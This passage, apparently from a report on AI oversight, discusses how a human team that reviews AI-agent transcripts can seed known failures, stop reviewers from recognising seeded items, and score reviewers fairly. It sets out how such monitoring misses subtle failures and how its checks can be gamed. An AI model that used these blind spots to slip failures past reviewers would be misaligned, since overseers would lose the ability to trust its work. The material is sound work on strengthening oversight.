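Forum AI's published method shares some parts with the invented programme. Candidates for its expert panels first work through ambiguous cases and cases that already have scores, so that Forum AI can see how thoroughly they reason rather than whether their answers match. Experts then label the same answers without seeing each other's labels, and a senior expert settles disagreements. If experts keep disagreeing about a standard, Forum AI revises it. Forum AI keeps about 65% of the prompts it gives to AI models the same from one round to the next so that results remain comparable. It keeps them secret so that developers can't tune their models to them.

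Forum AI's "calibration" is closer to training experts to agree. The experts give labels and reasons rather than probabilities, so their statistical calibration is unknown. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that expert consensus isn't the same as truth and that a different panel might have set different standards. DiagnosUs is closer to the invented programme because it uses seeded items and feedback, but its contestants assess pictures of cells rather than AI safety.

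### Do seeded items resemble real failures?

Airports test screeners by projecting fake threats onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that some of these images look unrealistic, either because they contain visual artefacts or because the threat is in a position it couldn't occupy in a real bag. Many countries require such systems, and an unrealistic image can affect a screener's job as well as the measurement of their performance.

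A review team must be sure of the answer to a seeded item, and the easiest way to be sure is to pick an obvious case. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a method for selecting highly certain questions for people who compare language models' answers. Such questions can expose inattentive annotators, but they are poorly suited to estimating how many subtle failures a careful reviewer misses. For that, the team needs items whose answers it knows from information the reviewer lacks, such as a sound transcript from which the team has deleted the test commands.

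Even well-made seeded items cover only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant, so random checks of passes are worth half the programme's extra resources. Colleagues check 1,300 passes a year and should find about seven failures among them if the team's true hit rate is 80%. If they find 20, the true hit rate is about 59% and the team is missing about 29 failures a week instead of ten, which means the seeded items were too easy or of the wrong kind.

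### Will reviewers learn to spot them?

Online labelling workers have often spotted control questions. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns against putting a few control questions into a large batch, because workers can identify them together and save their attention for those. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports that workers also flag control questions that come from a small pool and keep reappearing. Giving each control item to five reviewers saves the invented team money but carries the same risk, since one reviewer can warn the others.

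The second paper also reports a rule of thumb that the number of control questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a person gives. A reviewer who reads 1,600 transcripts a month would therefore get 40 control questions. But if the failure rate among them were 2.6%, as in the queue, only about one of the 40 would be a failure, so the rule is of little use for measuring a hit rate on rare events.

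A control item's metadata can reveal the expected answer. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) describes a test of 26 workers who had behaved suspiciously in earlier studies. Their answers led the researchers to recommend control items whose metadata don't match the expected answer. With the original control items, people had rated lightly compressed video 1.9 points worse than the uncompressed version. With redesigned items, which screened out 39% of submissions, the difference was 0.1 points, consistent with the theory that such light compression is invisible.

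Editing a transcript can leave similar traces, such as a missing step number or a gap in the timestamps. A team should renumber the steps and smooth the timestamps, then edit the seeded transcripts that contain no failure in the same way, so that signs of editing don't indicate a failure. Software can make many of these changes by rule while people check a sample, which makes a larger pool practical.

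The video researchers also added a second set of control items that they didn't use for screening. Participants who passed the first set answered 97.5% of the second correctly. A review team could likewise give feedback on some seeded items but not others. If reviewers catch 90% of the first kind but only 60% of the second, they have probably learned to recognise the first. Withholding feedback shouldn't lead to false reports to the developer, because the colleagues who check the flags can remove those on seeded items.

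### Will reviewers work for the score?

If a team judges reviewers only on how many seeded failures they catch, they have a reason to flag almost everything. Counting false alarms as well helps, but it still rewards reviewers for guessing how the team weighs catches against false alarms. The Brier score rewards them for reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes a transcript has a 30% chance of being a failure can expect a penalty of 0.21 if they write 0.3, and 0.57 if they write 0.9. DiagnosUs uses this type of scoring rule for probabilities.

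Prizes can undo that advantage. In the contests that Epping and colleagues studied, first place won $30, eighth to twelfth places won $1 each, and lower places won nothing. A contestant who expects to finish in the middle may do better by giving extreme probabilities and hoping for luck, since a mediocre score wins no more than a bad one. A review team that ranks its members, or rewards only the best, would give them the same incentive. With about three seeded failures per reviewer each week, a short-term ranking would also mostly reflect chance.
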